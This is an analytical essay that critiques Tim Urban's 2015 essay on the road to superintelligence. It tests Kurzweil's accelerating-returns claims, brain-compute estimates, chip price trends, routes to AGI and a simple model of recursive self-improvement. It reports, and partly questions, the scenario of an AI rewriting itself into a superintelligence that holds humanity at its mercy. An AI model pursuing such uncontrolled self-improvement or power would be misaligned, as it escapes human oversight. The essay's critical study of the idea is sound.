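# Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" (2015)

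## The essay, its three levels of AI and its readers

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) is a two-part illustrated essay about artificial intelligence. Part one, "The Road to Superintelligence", came out on 22 January 2015 on Wait But Why, a blog that Urban and a childhood friend, Andrew Finn, had started in 2013. Urban, who is not an AI researcher, writes very long posts on whatever topics interest him and illustrates them with stick figures. Before AI he had written about procrastination, religion and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien life).

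Urban explains in a note above the essay that it took three weeks to finish because he could hardly believe what he was reading and wanted to learn as much as he could. It then grew so long that he split it in two. On the podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), he said he had spent perhaps two weeks, or 80 hours, reading three books and about 200 articles, some of them academic papers, and had talked to nobody. He said he tries to reach five or six on a topic, on a scale where a PhD earns seven or eight and the world's leading expert is ten, and then to take the reader through the same material more pleasantly.

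Urban's main sources were the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the film-maker James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Very little of the argument is Urban's own, so testing it mostly means testing Kurzweil's and Bostrom's arguments, along with anything he lost or added in retelling them.

In the essay, which the technology site Gizmodo republished with permission, Urban argues that progress speeds up because more advanced societies advance faster. Kurzweil calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns. People who judge the next thirty years by the last thirty therefore expect too little change. The AI of 2015 did one kind of task at a time. A machine with general intelligence would need about as much computing power as a brain, which Urban expected to be affordable by 2025, and software that nobody knew how to write. Engineers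 might copy the brain, imitate evolution or build computers that do the research themselves. In surveys, the median expert thought such a machine would more likely than not exist by 2040. It would not stop at the human level, since it would be faster than a brain, could be larger, and could work on its own design. Each improvement would make the next one easier, until the machine was far more intelligent than any human. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Urban concludes that all living things would then be at the machine's mercy, because intelligence brings power. His sequel, *Our Immortality or Extinction* (2015), followed on 27 January and covers the good and bad consequences.

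The most careful early critic was Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on how to keep superintelligent machines in line with human interests. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), dated 20 May, Muehlhauser quoted many sentences from both parts and put a correction under each. He agreed with the posts in general but thought many details needed correcting or clarifying, and he admitted that some of his comments were nit-picky. For example, when Urban called the human brain the most complex object in the known universe, Muehlhauser answered that an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons. Other comments addressed whole steps of the argument, such as how anyone would get to human-level AI. Muehlhauser was hardly neutral, because MIRI shared Urban's worry and he closed by inviting gifted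 mathematicians to apply for a job there. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than his corrections, which he had no motive to invent.

### Narrow, general and super

Urban sorts AI by what he calls its calibre. *Artificial narrow intelligence* (ANI) specialises in one area. For example, a program that can beat the world chess champion but can't work out a better way to store data on a hard drive is ANI. Urban considered ANI already widespread in 2015, in the computers that control a car's anti-lock brakes, spam filters that adapt to their user, Google Translate, and the software that picks an arriving plane's gate. He thinks such a system can at worst cause an isolated disaster, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly took a trillion dollars off the stock market.

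Urban defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a computer that can do "any intellectual task that a human being can". He uses the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's description of intelligence, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, and says an AGI would do all of these as easily as a person does.

Urban uses Bostrom's definition of *artificial superintelligence* (ASI): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original work in science to good judgement and getting on with people. He counts a machine slightly smarter than a person as ASI, and also one that is trillions of times smarter, though he gives no unit for measuring this. Part two distinguishes superintelligence of *speed* from superintelligence of *quality*, which Urban cares more about. A machine that thought like a human but a million times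 faster would have the first kind, and could do a decade's thinking in five minutes. To illustrate the second, Urban writes that a chimpanzee whose brain was sped up thousands of times still couldn't work out how to assemble an intricate model with custom tools. A chimpanzee can get used to the sight of a skyscraper, but it will never grasp that somebody built it. The gap between an ASI and humans might be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

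Muehlhauser had two complaints about the bottom level, ANI. Urban describes it as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds a human's at a specific thing. Muehlhauser replied that this is the goal, and that many narrow systems don't reach it. Chess computers reliably beat people, while Go computers did not yet, "but they will soon". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol ten months later. Urban had also written that each ANI innovation lays another brick on the road to AGI. Muehlhauser thought that most would be dead ends, which other methods would overtake, because that had been the pattern in AI so far. There are examples to support each view. The transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017, and translation is on Urban's list of narrow tasks. IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion Watson is on the same list, but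 it contributed very little to today's models.

### Why the gap looked wide

Urban thought the step from ANI to AGI was very hard because the tasks that are difficult for computers are not the ones people expect. A computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a split second and beat anyone at chess, but he writes that looking at an animal and telling whether it is a dog or a cat is "spectacularly difficult" for one. Google was spending billions to get a machine to understand a paragraph from a six-year-old's picture book. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who said that AI could by then do essentially everything that requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking.

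This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who set it out in the 1980s. Urban doesn't use the name but gives the usual explanation, that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have tuned animals to see, reach and move. Stretching out a hand takes a long series of coordinated operations by the eyes, shoulder, elbow and wrist, but it feels effortless because the brain has excellent software for it. Chess and long multiplication are too new for any animal to have evolved to be good at them, so a computer doesn't have to be very good to outperform people.

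This is a good account of why some things feel easy, and Muehlhauser called the paradox roughly true, but the examples are weaker. In 2007 Microsoft researchers built Asirra, a website check meant to tell people from software, on the assumption that only people could sort photographs of cats and dogs. By early 2014, the winning program in a public contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, had sorted pictures from the Asirra collection with almost 99% accuracy. Urban's essay used the cat-and-dog example anyway about a year later, and in a later talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he was still telling audiences that AI failed on small pointy-eared dogs.

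Urban made the opposite mistake with translation, which he lists with calculus and financial strategy among the things that are "mind-numbingly easy" for a computer. Muehlhauser objected that billions of dollars of effort had not produced a system as good as a mid-level human translator, and he expected that to stay true for at least another ten years. Urban's own examples are also in tension, because a good translator has to understand the text, and he uses the picture-book example to show that computers can't understand even a simple one. Google Translate in 2015 gave people the gist of a foreign page, and Urban seems to have concluded from its usefulness that translation was solved.

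Ordinary chatbots can now explain a children's picture book and describe the kind of photograph that Urban thought a computer would see only as a collage of flat shapes. Of the "easy" abilities he lists, movement has remained difficult for machines the longest. These advances weaken his evidence that the gap was wide, some of which, such as the difficulty of telling a dog from a cat, was already out of date when he published. But his larger claim was that people underestimate how fast AI is advancing, and his own failure to notice a solved problem supports that claim, if anything.

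### One ladder or several

Urban describes the AI revolution as the road from artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), through artificial general intelligence (AGI), to artificial superintelligence (ASI), but his definitions don't quite support a single sequence because they use two scales. ANI is defined by its breadth, since it does only one thing, perhaps far better than any person. AGI and ASI are both broad and differ in their level of intelligence. Putting all three in one sequence leaves no place for a system that is broad but uneven in ability.

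The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are uneven. They prove major theorems but still guess when they don't know a fact. They are not narrow, since the same model can write software, discuss a contract and translate a poem. They are also not AGI on a strict reading of "any intellectual task that a human being can", because failing at one ordinary task that a person can do is enough to disqualify them. Yet in some fields they are well past the AGI level. On Urban's wording, a machine could outdo the best humans in many fields without being an AGI, then become both an AGI and something close to an ASI once it could do the last remaining human task.

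In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure progress towards it with a profile of ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and long-term memory. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The scheme treats making up facts as a failure of memory retrieval.

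Hendrycks and colleagues' score describes current systems much better than a ladder does, because it shows how uneven their abilities are. However, the score for each ability is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove gets the same tenth of the total for mathematics as one that is merely competent. The score measures the distance to Urban's second level and would not register that a system had passed the third in one field. The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who thinks that learning from experience matters more than hearing or speed will get a different total from the same results.

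The three levels were still useful to a general reader in 2015, when people called all three AI. They distinguished a spam filter from a machine as intelligent as a human, and both from a machine more intelligent than any human.

### Readers

The essay spread quickly, and by the time part two came out, part one had about 22,000 shares on social media. At least one admirer was by then predicting that the two parts would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years. On LessWrong, a forum where people had argued about AI risk for years, the post *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence* recommended part one as clear and as urgent "without signaling paranoia or fringe-ness". One commenter who already knew all the core ideas still came away with a firmer grasp of them. Urban reworded the 2040 forecast after another commenter objected to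 his phrasing.

The prediction was fair. On 4 February, Kottke (2015) shared the essay with readers of a well-known general-interest blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. By May, Muehlhauser thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In June, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a short recommendation by Guan (2015), *Wait But Why*, which called the series a "perfect primer for the layperson".

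Elon Musk phoned Urban that April and suggested that he write about Tesla and SpaceX. In the first of the resulting posts, on Wait But Why (2015), Urban reports that Musk named AI safety as one of the three things he thinks about most, and that such sincere concern from someone who knew so much about AI was frightening. Urban doesn't say whether the AI essay prompted the call. An undated World Science Festival biography, *Tim Urban*, lists Musk among the blog's readers, but that isn't an endorsement of this essay.

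Only one anecdote bears on whether the essay drew people into AI safety work. Urban told Y Combinator that two students approached him after a talk at MIT, one working at SpaceX and one about to go into AI, both because of his posts. He was delighted and estimated that this amounted to 120 years of human effort. But going into AI is not the same as working on its safety, and Urban recognized the difference. In the same interview, he complained that the field rewards people for building and hardly at all for making things safe, and he hoped that a breakthrough in safety might one day make someone the biggest celebrity in the world.

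Urban also later sounded more guarded about his own views. In 2015 he assured readers that everything he was about to tell them was "real science and real forecasts". Three years later he said that when people ask for his stance on AI, he gives them one person's position and then another's, and adds that one seems a little more credible to him, "but who knows?"

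## Evidence from trends: accelerating progress and cheaper computing

Urban begins his case with history, imagining a man from 1750 brought to 2015 and shown cars, live sport from a thousand miles away, and a phone that plays old recordings and draws maps. Urban thinks the shock might kill him. If the man went home and wanted to shock someone else as badly, going back another 250 years wouldn't be enough. A visitor from 1500 would be amazed by much of 1750 but would survive seeing everyday life there. The man would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, who had never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. To do the same, the hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people he could surprise with fire and language.

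Urban calls each of these spans a Die Progress Unit (DPU), meaning enough progress to kill a visitor from the start of the span. The first took over 100,000 years, the second about 12,000 (nearly 14,000 by his own dates) and the third 265. In a later talk, he made George Washington the traveller. Knowledge at Wharton called the unit "tongue-in-cheek but not entirely".

Urban takes the explanation from Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology evolves, and each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the rate of growth itself. Kurzweil thought the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years.

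Urban's figures match those in Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist. Kurzweil reckoned that the achievements of the 20th century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. He expected the world to achieve as much again by 2014, and as much again in the seven years after that. He expected the 21st century to bring roughly 1,000 times the progress of the 20th.

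These claims all follow from one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, so the thousandfold figure is only as reliable as that assumption, which Kurzweil bases on his own judgement of how often a fundamental change of method occurs. He writes that the first twenty years of the 20th century saw more advancement than the entire 19th, but a historian could easily argue the opposite, since the 19th century had the railway, the telegraph, anaesthesia and the telephone.

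The DPU has the same weakness. It measures how shocked Urban imagines somebody would be, and he picked the dates. Three spans are also too few to show how fast DPUs are shrinking. The second DPU was about a seventh as long as the first, and the third about a fiftieth as long as the second. The next one would end around 2050 if it shrank by the first ratio, but in 2020 if it shrank by the second.

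The spans also don't fit the steady exponential growth that Urban wants readers to imagine. If progress doubles at a fixed pace, going from one unit to two takes one doubling time, and going from two to three takes about 0.6 doubling times. A fiftyfold drop from one span to the next requires either faster-than-exponential growth, which Kurzweil claims, or a break with the past. Urban's dates put the arrival of farming inside one span and the Industrial Revolution inside the next, so they fit a story of two big jumps just as well.

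### Whether progress sped up

Urban knew that progress didn't seem to be accelerating in the years just before 2015. He explained this, again following Kurzweil, by saying that progress comes in S-curves. A new method improves slowly at first, then very fast, then levels off as people exhaust it, and another method takes over. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. Someone who looks only at the last few years may be looking at the flat part of an S-curve. Urban put 1995 to 2007 on the steep part, because of the web, social networks and smartphones, and thought 2008 to 2015 was less groundbreaking. He guessed that a new growth spurt "might be brewing right now".

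Urban suggested in 2015 that a new growth spurt might be brewing, and it was. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had started to beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, and a decade later it gave the public chatbots. This was probably the best prediction in Urban's opening argument. But he couldn't have derived it from the S-curve, because an S-curve fits any record of progress. Fast progress counts as the steep part, and slow progress can always count as a pause before the next steep part, because the argument doesn't limit how long a pause can last.

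Urban also claims that the acceleration is visible within a lifetime. In *Back to the Future* (1985), a teenager travels to 1955 and finds that televisions are a novelty and soda is cheap. Urban argues that a teenager of 2015 would be far more lost in 1985, which he describes as a time before personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. (Personal computers and mobile phones were already on sale in 1985, though few people had either.) He concludes that the world changed much more from 1985 to 2015 than from 1955 to 1985, because it was already more advanced in 1985 than in 1955.

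Muehlhauser warned that this claim is heavily debated and that its truth depends on what Urban means by the rate of advancement. It might be true for information technology but not for energy and transport. He listed Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel, Robert Gordon and Jonathan Huebner among those who think innovation in general has slowed, and Scott Alexander, John Smart and George Gilder among their critics.

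The case for a slowdown is strong. Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had already used up easy sources of growth, such as free land and bright children who had received little schooling. Gordon studied total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, which is economists' closest measure of technical progress. He found that it grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and only about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014. Urban's earlier span includes fifteen of the faster years, and his later span includes none. Productivity statistics do miss a lot, especially free services such as web search and maps, but the omissions would have to be enormous to reverse Gordon's comparison.

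The findings in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) challenge Kurzweil's explanation that advanced societies progress faster because they are advanced. If he were right, each researcher should achieve more over time, but in almost every field the paper examined, each achieved less. Even for computer chips, keeping up the same pace of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers. That agrees with Kurzweil's second feedback, the one about money, but contradicts his first. The number of researchers also can't keep growing like this forever unless machines join them, which is the extreme case of Urban's argument.

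Information technology does seem to differ from other technologies, and Kurzweil's forecasts are evidence for this. In The Futurist he expected society to feel the full effects of a revolution in genetics by 2020. He thought the effects of nanotechnology, including microscopic robots in the bloodstream, would be obvious by the mid to late 2020s, a few years before human-level AI in 2029. AI is much closer to his schedule than the robots are. As Muehlhauser noted, most of Urban's essay doesn't depend on the outcome of the wider debate. Urban's argument about AI depends on better computers and software, not on progress in fields such as aviation.

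Urban thought that, if Kurzweil was right, people might be as astonished by 2030 as the man from 1750 was by 2015. In 2027, a visitor from 2015 would recognise almost everything in the street. Talking to a computer would amaze them, especially if they were a programmer. But Urban's test was whether the sight of everyday life would shock a visitor to death, and it wouldn't. Kurzweil's own estimate has held up even less well. He expected two 20th centuries' worth of progress between 2000 and 2021, but it is hard to find even one in that period to match the century that brought the aeroplane, antibiotics and electricity in ordinary homes.

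### How much computing a brain does

Urban's argument about hardware uses a unit that people can check, calculations per second (cps). To estimate the brain's total, Kurzweil looked for regions whose work engineers could already reproduce on a computer. He then scaled up the number of calculations the computer needed to cover the whole brain.

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina contains about 0.02 grams of nerve tissue that processes images, and Moravec counted ten million detections of edges and movement there every second. From his work on robot vision, he thought a computer needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that tissue, so matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. An estimate from the parts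 of the brain that locate sounds also gave about 10¹⁴, and one from a simulated piece of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, gave about 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side. Urban writes that the totals always came out at around 10¹⁶, but they were ten to a hundred times lower. In *A conversation on creating a mind*, Kurzweil (2022) still gives about 10¹⁴ as his estimate and 10¹⁶ as the top of a cautious range.

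Scaling by weight assumes that a piece of retina is typical of the brain, but there is no particular reason to think it is. The most thorough later attempt, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), relies much less on that assumption. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave more weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. By those estimates, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, since neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

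Urban's 10¹⁶ is well inside that range, so his target was reasonable. The width of the range matters more than Kurzweil allowed. He wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years, which is true only if computing gets cheaper very quickly. Going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ takes about 13 doublings in computing per dollar, or 13 years at one doubling a year and 27 years at one every two years.

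### What $1,000 buys

One computer had already passed the brain by this measure in 2015. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world, ran at about 34 quadrillion (3.4 × 10¹⁶) cps, according to the essay as it appeared on Gizmodo. It cost $390 million, filled 720 square metres and used 24 megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Urban therefore followed Kurzweil in asking how many cps a person could buy for $1,000. He thought AGI could become a real part of life once that sum bought 10¹⁶ cps.

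Urban estimated that $1,000 could buy about 10 trillion calculations per second (cps) in 2015, a thousandth of the human level. It had bought about a trillionth of that level in 1985, a billionth in 1995 and a millionth in 2005, so he expected it to buy as much computing power as a human brain has by 2025.

Urban's projection assumes faster growth than the law he cites for it. He gets his optimistic date of 2025 by following Kurzweil's graph, and his series grows a thousandfold every decade, which takes ten doublings, or one a year. But he describes Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, which gives five doublings in a decade, or 32-fold growth. At that pace, $1,000 would have bought about 320 trillion cps in 2025, some 3% of the target, and would reach the full target in 2035.

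Kurzweil argued for the faster pace by counting the speed of transistors as well as the number that fit on a chip, which is what Moore's law usually describes. He reasoned that transistors packed closer together also run faster, so doubling both number and speed gives a fourfold gain every two years. He calculated that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2001, and he expected the pace to keep quickening. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a new method, such as three-dimensional chips, would take over, as had happened four times before. But clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, so the speed gains that made up half of his argument for yearly doubling had ended about ten years before Urban used the result.

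Nvidia's RTX 5080 provides a convenient test for 2025. The graphics card, of a kind that also runs AI programs, went on sale that January for $999, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080*. Its speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, because a 32-bit number has more digits than a 4-bit one and takes more work to multiply. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* lists the card's peak speed in each format. The last row of the table shows the average for AI chips sold at the end of 2025, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing.

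| What about $1,000 bought in 2025 | Precision | Operations per second | Share of Urban's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 32-bit | 56 trillion | 0.6% |
| RTX 5080 | 16-bit | 113–225 trillion | 1–2% |
| RTX 5080 | 4-bit | 900 trillion | 9% |
| RTX 5080, skipping zeros | 4-bit | 1.8 quadrillion | 18% |
| Average AI chip | 16-bit | about 90 trillion | 0.9% |

Urban's predicted date was wrong by every measure compared here. The shortfall ranges from about sixfold to about 180-fold, excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. His 2015 figure of 10 trillion calculations per second was about right for a graphics card of the time at 32 bits. On that basis, the improvement over ten years was less than sixfold, while his prediction required a thousandfold improvement.

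The 32-bit comparison is too harsh, though. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that AI training typically uses lower precision, which is faster. Much of the gain since 2015 came from the discovery that neural networks tolerate very imprecise arithmetic. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* advertises 1,801 trillion AI operations a second, which matches the 4-bit figure with zeros skipped. That is 180 times the 10 trillion of 2015 and well ahead of Moore's law, but the two figures count different kinds of operations. Kurzweil and Urban never specified how precise a "calculation" has to be. Kurzweil's own recent figure, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, is half a trillion calculations a second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 buys a twentieth of 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

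The result depends just as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 16-bit precision, the $999 card exceeds Kurzweil's original estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, but it exceeds Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ only in its fastest mode.

The recent trend is much slower than yearly doubling. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which doubles it every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then jumped when Nvidia's next generation arrived. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics chips put the doubling time at about two and a half years, or just over two for those used in machine learning. If the 49% rate holds, $1,000 spent on average AI chips will buy 10¹⁶ operations a second at 16 bits in the late 2030s. That is not far from 2035, the date that Urban's own version of Moore's law implies.

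### More hardware, and less need for it

AGI will arrive with brain-level hardware only if the software is ready by then. Urban and Kurzweil both accept this, but Kurzweil argues that the software will be ready in time because knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Kurzweil never measures this progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware. His argument therefore doesn't establish whether the software will be ready before or after the hardware.

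Muehlhauser questioned whether an AGI would need as much computing power as a brain. He expected computers to overtake the brain before anyone knew how to build an AGI, but he thought an efficient AGI might need far less computing power, since a plane isn't built much like a bird and evolution is "a very dumb designer". Extra computing power lets designers succeed with a worse design.

Prices since then show how much room there was for better design. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running language models on standard tests at different dates. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. Chips improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the fall must have come from other sources, such as smaller models, better algorithms and perhaps thinner profit margins.

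Urban's measure also leaves out training. It covers only the computation needed to run a mind, but developers must train a neural network before they can use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about ten billion operations to classify a picture and about a billion times as many to learn how. A computer that could run an AGI might be far too weak to train it.

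Developers bought more machines instead of waiting for $1,000 machines to get that good. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth came from better value per chip, which improved 1.5-fold a year (3.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5). Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending, which is another example of Kurzweil's second feedback. A measure that fixes the budget at $1,000 leaves that spending out.

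The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so the site can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹. That equals 150,000 brains by Urban's figure, and it exceeds the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thought almost certainly enough to match one brain. The largest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, or about 7 kilowatts per brain by Urban's figure, compared with about 7 megawatts for Tianhe-2, which calculated at higher precision. A real brain is still more than 300 times as energy-efficient as the largest sites.

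Urban expected powerful AI to spread once ordinary buyers could afford hardware with the computing power of a human brain. It spread earlier because people could use a small share of someone else's data centre over the internet, often for free.

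## Evidence from engineering and theory: routes to human-level AI and the intelligence explosion

Urban found three strategies for writing the software an AGI would need, called them "far-fetched", and predicted that one would eventually work.

### Three routes to the software

One strategy is to copy the brain. The mild form is an artificial neural network, whose connections start out random. Training strengthens the connections that lead to right answers and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. The extreme form is whole brain emulation, in which a real brain is sliced thinly, the slices are scanned, and a reconstruction is run on a computer. Urban wrote that researchers had just done this for a flatworm with 302 neurons, and that an ant and then a mouse might follow. Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." The essay has since been partly corrected. Gizmodo's copy now reads "we've not yet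 just recently been able to" emulate the worm, but two sentences later Urban still reasons as if it had been "conquered".

The worm, *C. elegans*, is actually a roundworm. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but by 2025 no model reproduced everything the worm does. Mapping of larger brains has advanced quickly. Researchers published maps of a whole fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024 and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025. But these maps give only hints of how strongly each connection acts and don't show how it changes with experience. Muehlhauser had expected scanning and neuroscience to lag far behind computing power.

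Urban's second strategy is to imitate evolution. Programs compete at tasks, the winners' code gets merged, and the losers are eliminated. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works roughly this way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the next round builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power, and it sped up part of the training of Google's own AI models. Urban had written that automating the evaluation would be the challenge, and AlphaEvolve only works on problems where solutions can be scored automatically.

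The last strategy is to build a computer that does AI research and rewrites its own code. Urban thought this might be the most promising, and claimed that most current models for reaching AGI involved self-improvement. Muehlhauser questioned that claim, asking "They do? Says who?" He said almost nobody was working directly on recursive self-improvement, and he expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI.

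Today's general AI systems came from large neural networks. Urban mentions neural networks only as an example of copying the brain, and Muehlhauser thought them a poor example because they date back to the 1940s and mimic the brain only in the most basic sense. He was right about the resemblance, but engineers didn't need a closer one to build general systems. They made the networks enormous and trained them on huge amounts of text. People did most of that work, as Muehlhauser expected, though AI now does a growing share.

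### Good's argument and the machine's advantages

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The new machine could then design a better one again, and people would soon be far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

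This is a good reason to expect a better successor, but not to expect the second improvement to take less time than the first. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly. Urban asserts without argument that a machine that has raised itself to Einstein's level "has an easier time" with the next step and can make bigger leaps.

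Urban starts with a machine at the human level, rather than one far more intelligent than people as Good did, so he also has to explain why it would surpass people. He lists several advantages computers have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and the processors of 2015 ran ten million times faster. A computer can fill a building, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Computers don't tire, their memories are more precise, and engineers can edit their software. A whole network of machines could also learn at once whatever one of them learns.

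The ten-million-fold figure is a misleading guide to the speed of thought. A brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once, and a language model needs billions of operations to produce one word. Current models write perhaps a few dozen times as fast as a person talks. Copying has probably mattered more than speed, because a company that has trained a good model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

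Those copies don't yet pool what they learn on the job the way Urban imagined. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The absence of dissent among machines, which Urban counted as a strength, may be a weakness in research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models.

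### From the village idiot to Einstein

Urban argues that people exaggerate how much humans differ in intelligence. On a scale that includes animals and superintelligence, what Bostrom calls the "village idiot" is very close to Einstein. Urban therefore expects a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range to pass the top almost immediately, taking people by surprise.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a useful test. Secondary-school pupils get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, for a total of 42 points. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four problems and scored 28, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and one solution took three days. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems in ordinary language within the time limit and scored high enough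 for a gold medal. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

AI thus took two years to go from a silver medal to sharing first place, but everyone who competes at the Olympiad is already far above average, so 2021 is a fairer starting point. That year, OpenAI published a set of primary-school word problems, and a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems solved only about a third of them. AI went from there to a perfect Olympiad score in about five years. Chess took longer, with 30 years between a program's first tournament win against a person in 1967 and the first match win against the world champion in 1997.

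The human range in mathematics does look fairly narrow, because five years is short compared with the decades AI took to reach the level of a schoolchild. But five years was long enough for everybody to watch the progress. Urban also imagined one general intelligence passing people all at once, but AI's abilities have been too uneven for that. In the summer of the silver medal result, popular chatbots still answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

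### Ninety minutes to superintelligence

Urban then says that, after decades of work, a computer could come to understand the world as well as a four-year-old and, within an hour, produce the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes after that, he says, it could be an ASI, "170,000 times more intelligent than a human".

The figure of 170,000 has no defined scale. IQ can't supply one, because an IQ score measures how a person compares with other people, not an amount of intelligence that can be multiplied. Urban also mentions an IQ of 12,952, which is only about 130 times the average score. If the figure means that some measurable ability doubled repeatedly, it would take a little over 17 doublings, each lasting about five minutes, whereas training a leading model takes weeks or months.

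The physics in Urban's story has a similar problem. Muehlhauser pointed out that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow on the story's timescale. A machine might write down a dozen candidate theories in an hour, but experiments would have to show which one was true. He added that only a minority of experts expected a very fast step from AGI to ASI.

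### How fast the loop could run

A simple model shows what an intelligence explosion would need. In this model, hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. Software quality is defined to double when the same chips can do twice as much research. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

With *r* = 2, software doubles in quality whenever the total amount of research grows by 41%. Each doubling then takes 41% more work than the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are:

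| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | about 110 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | no limit |

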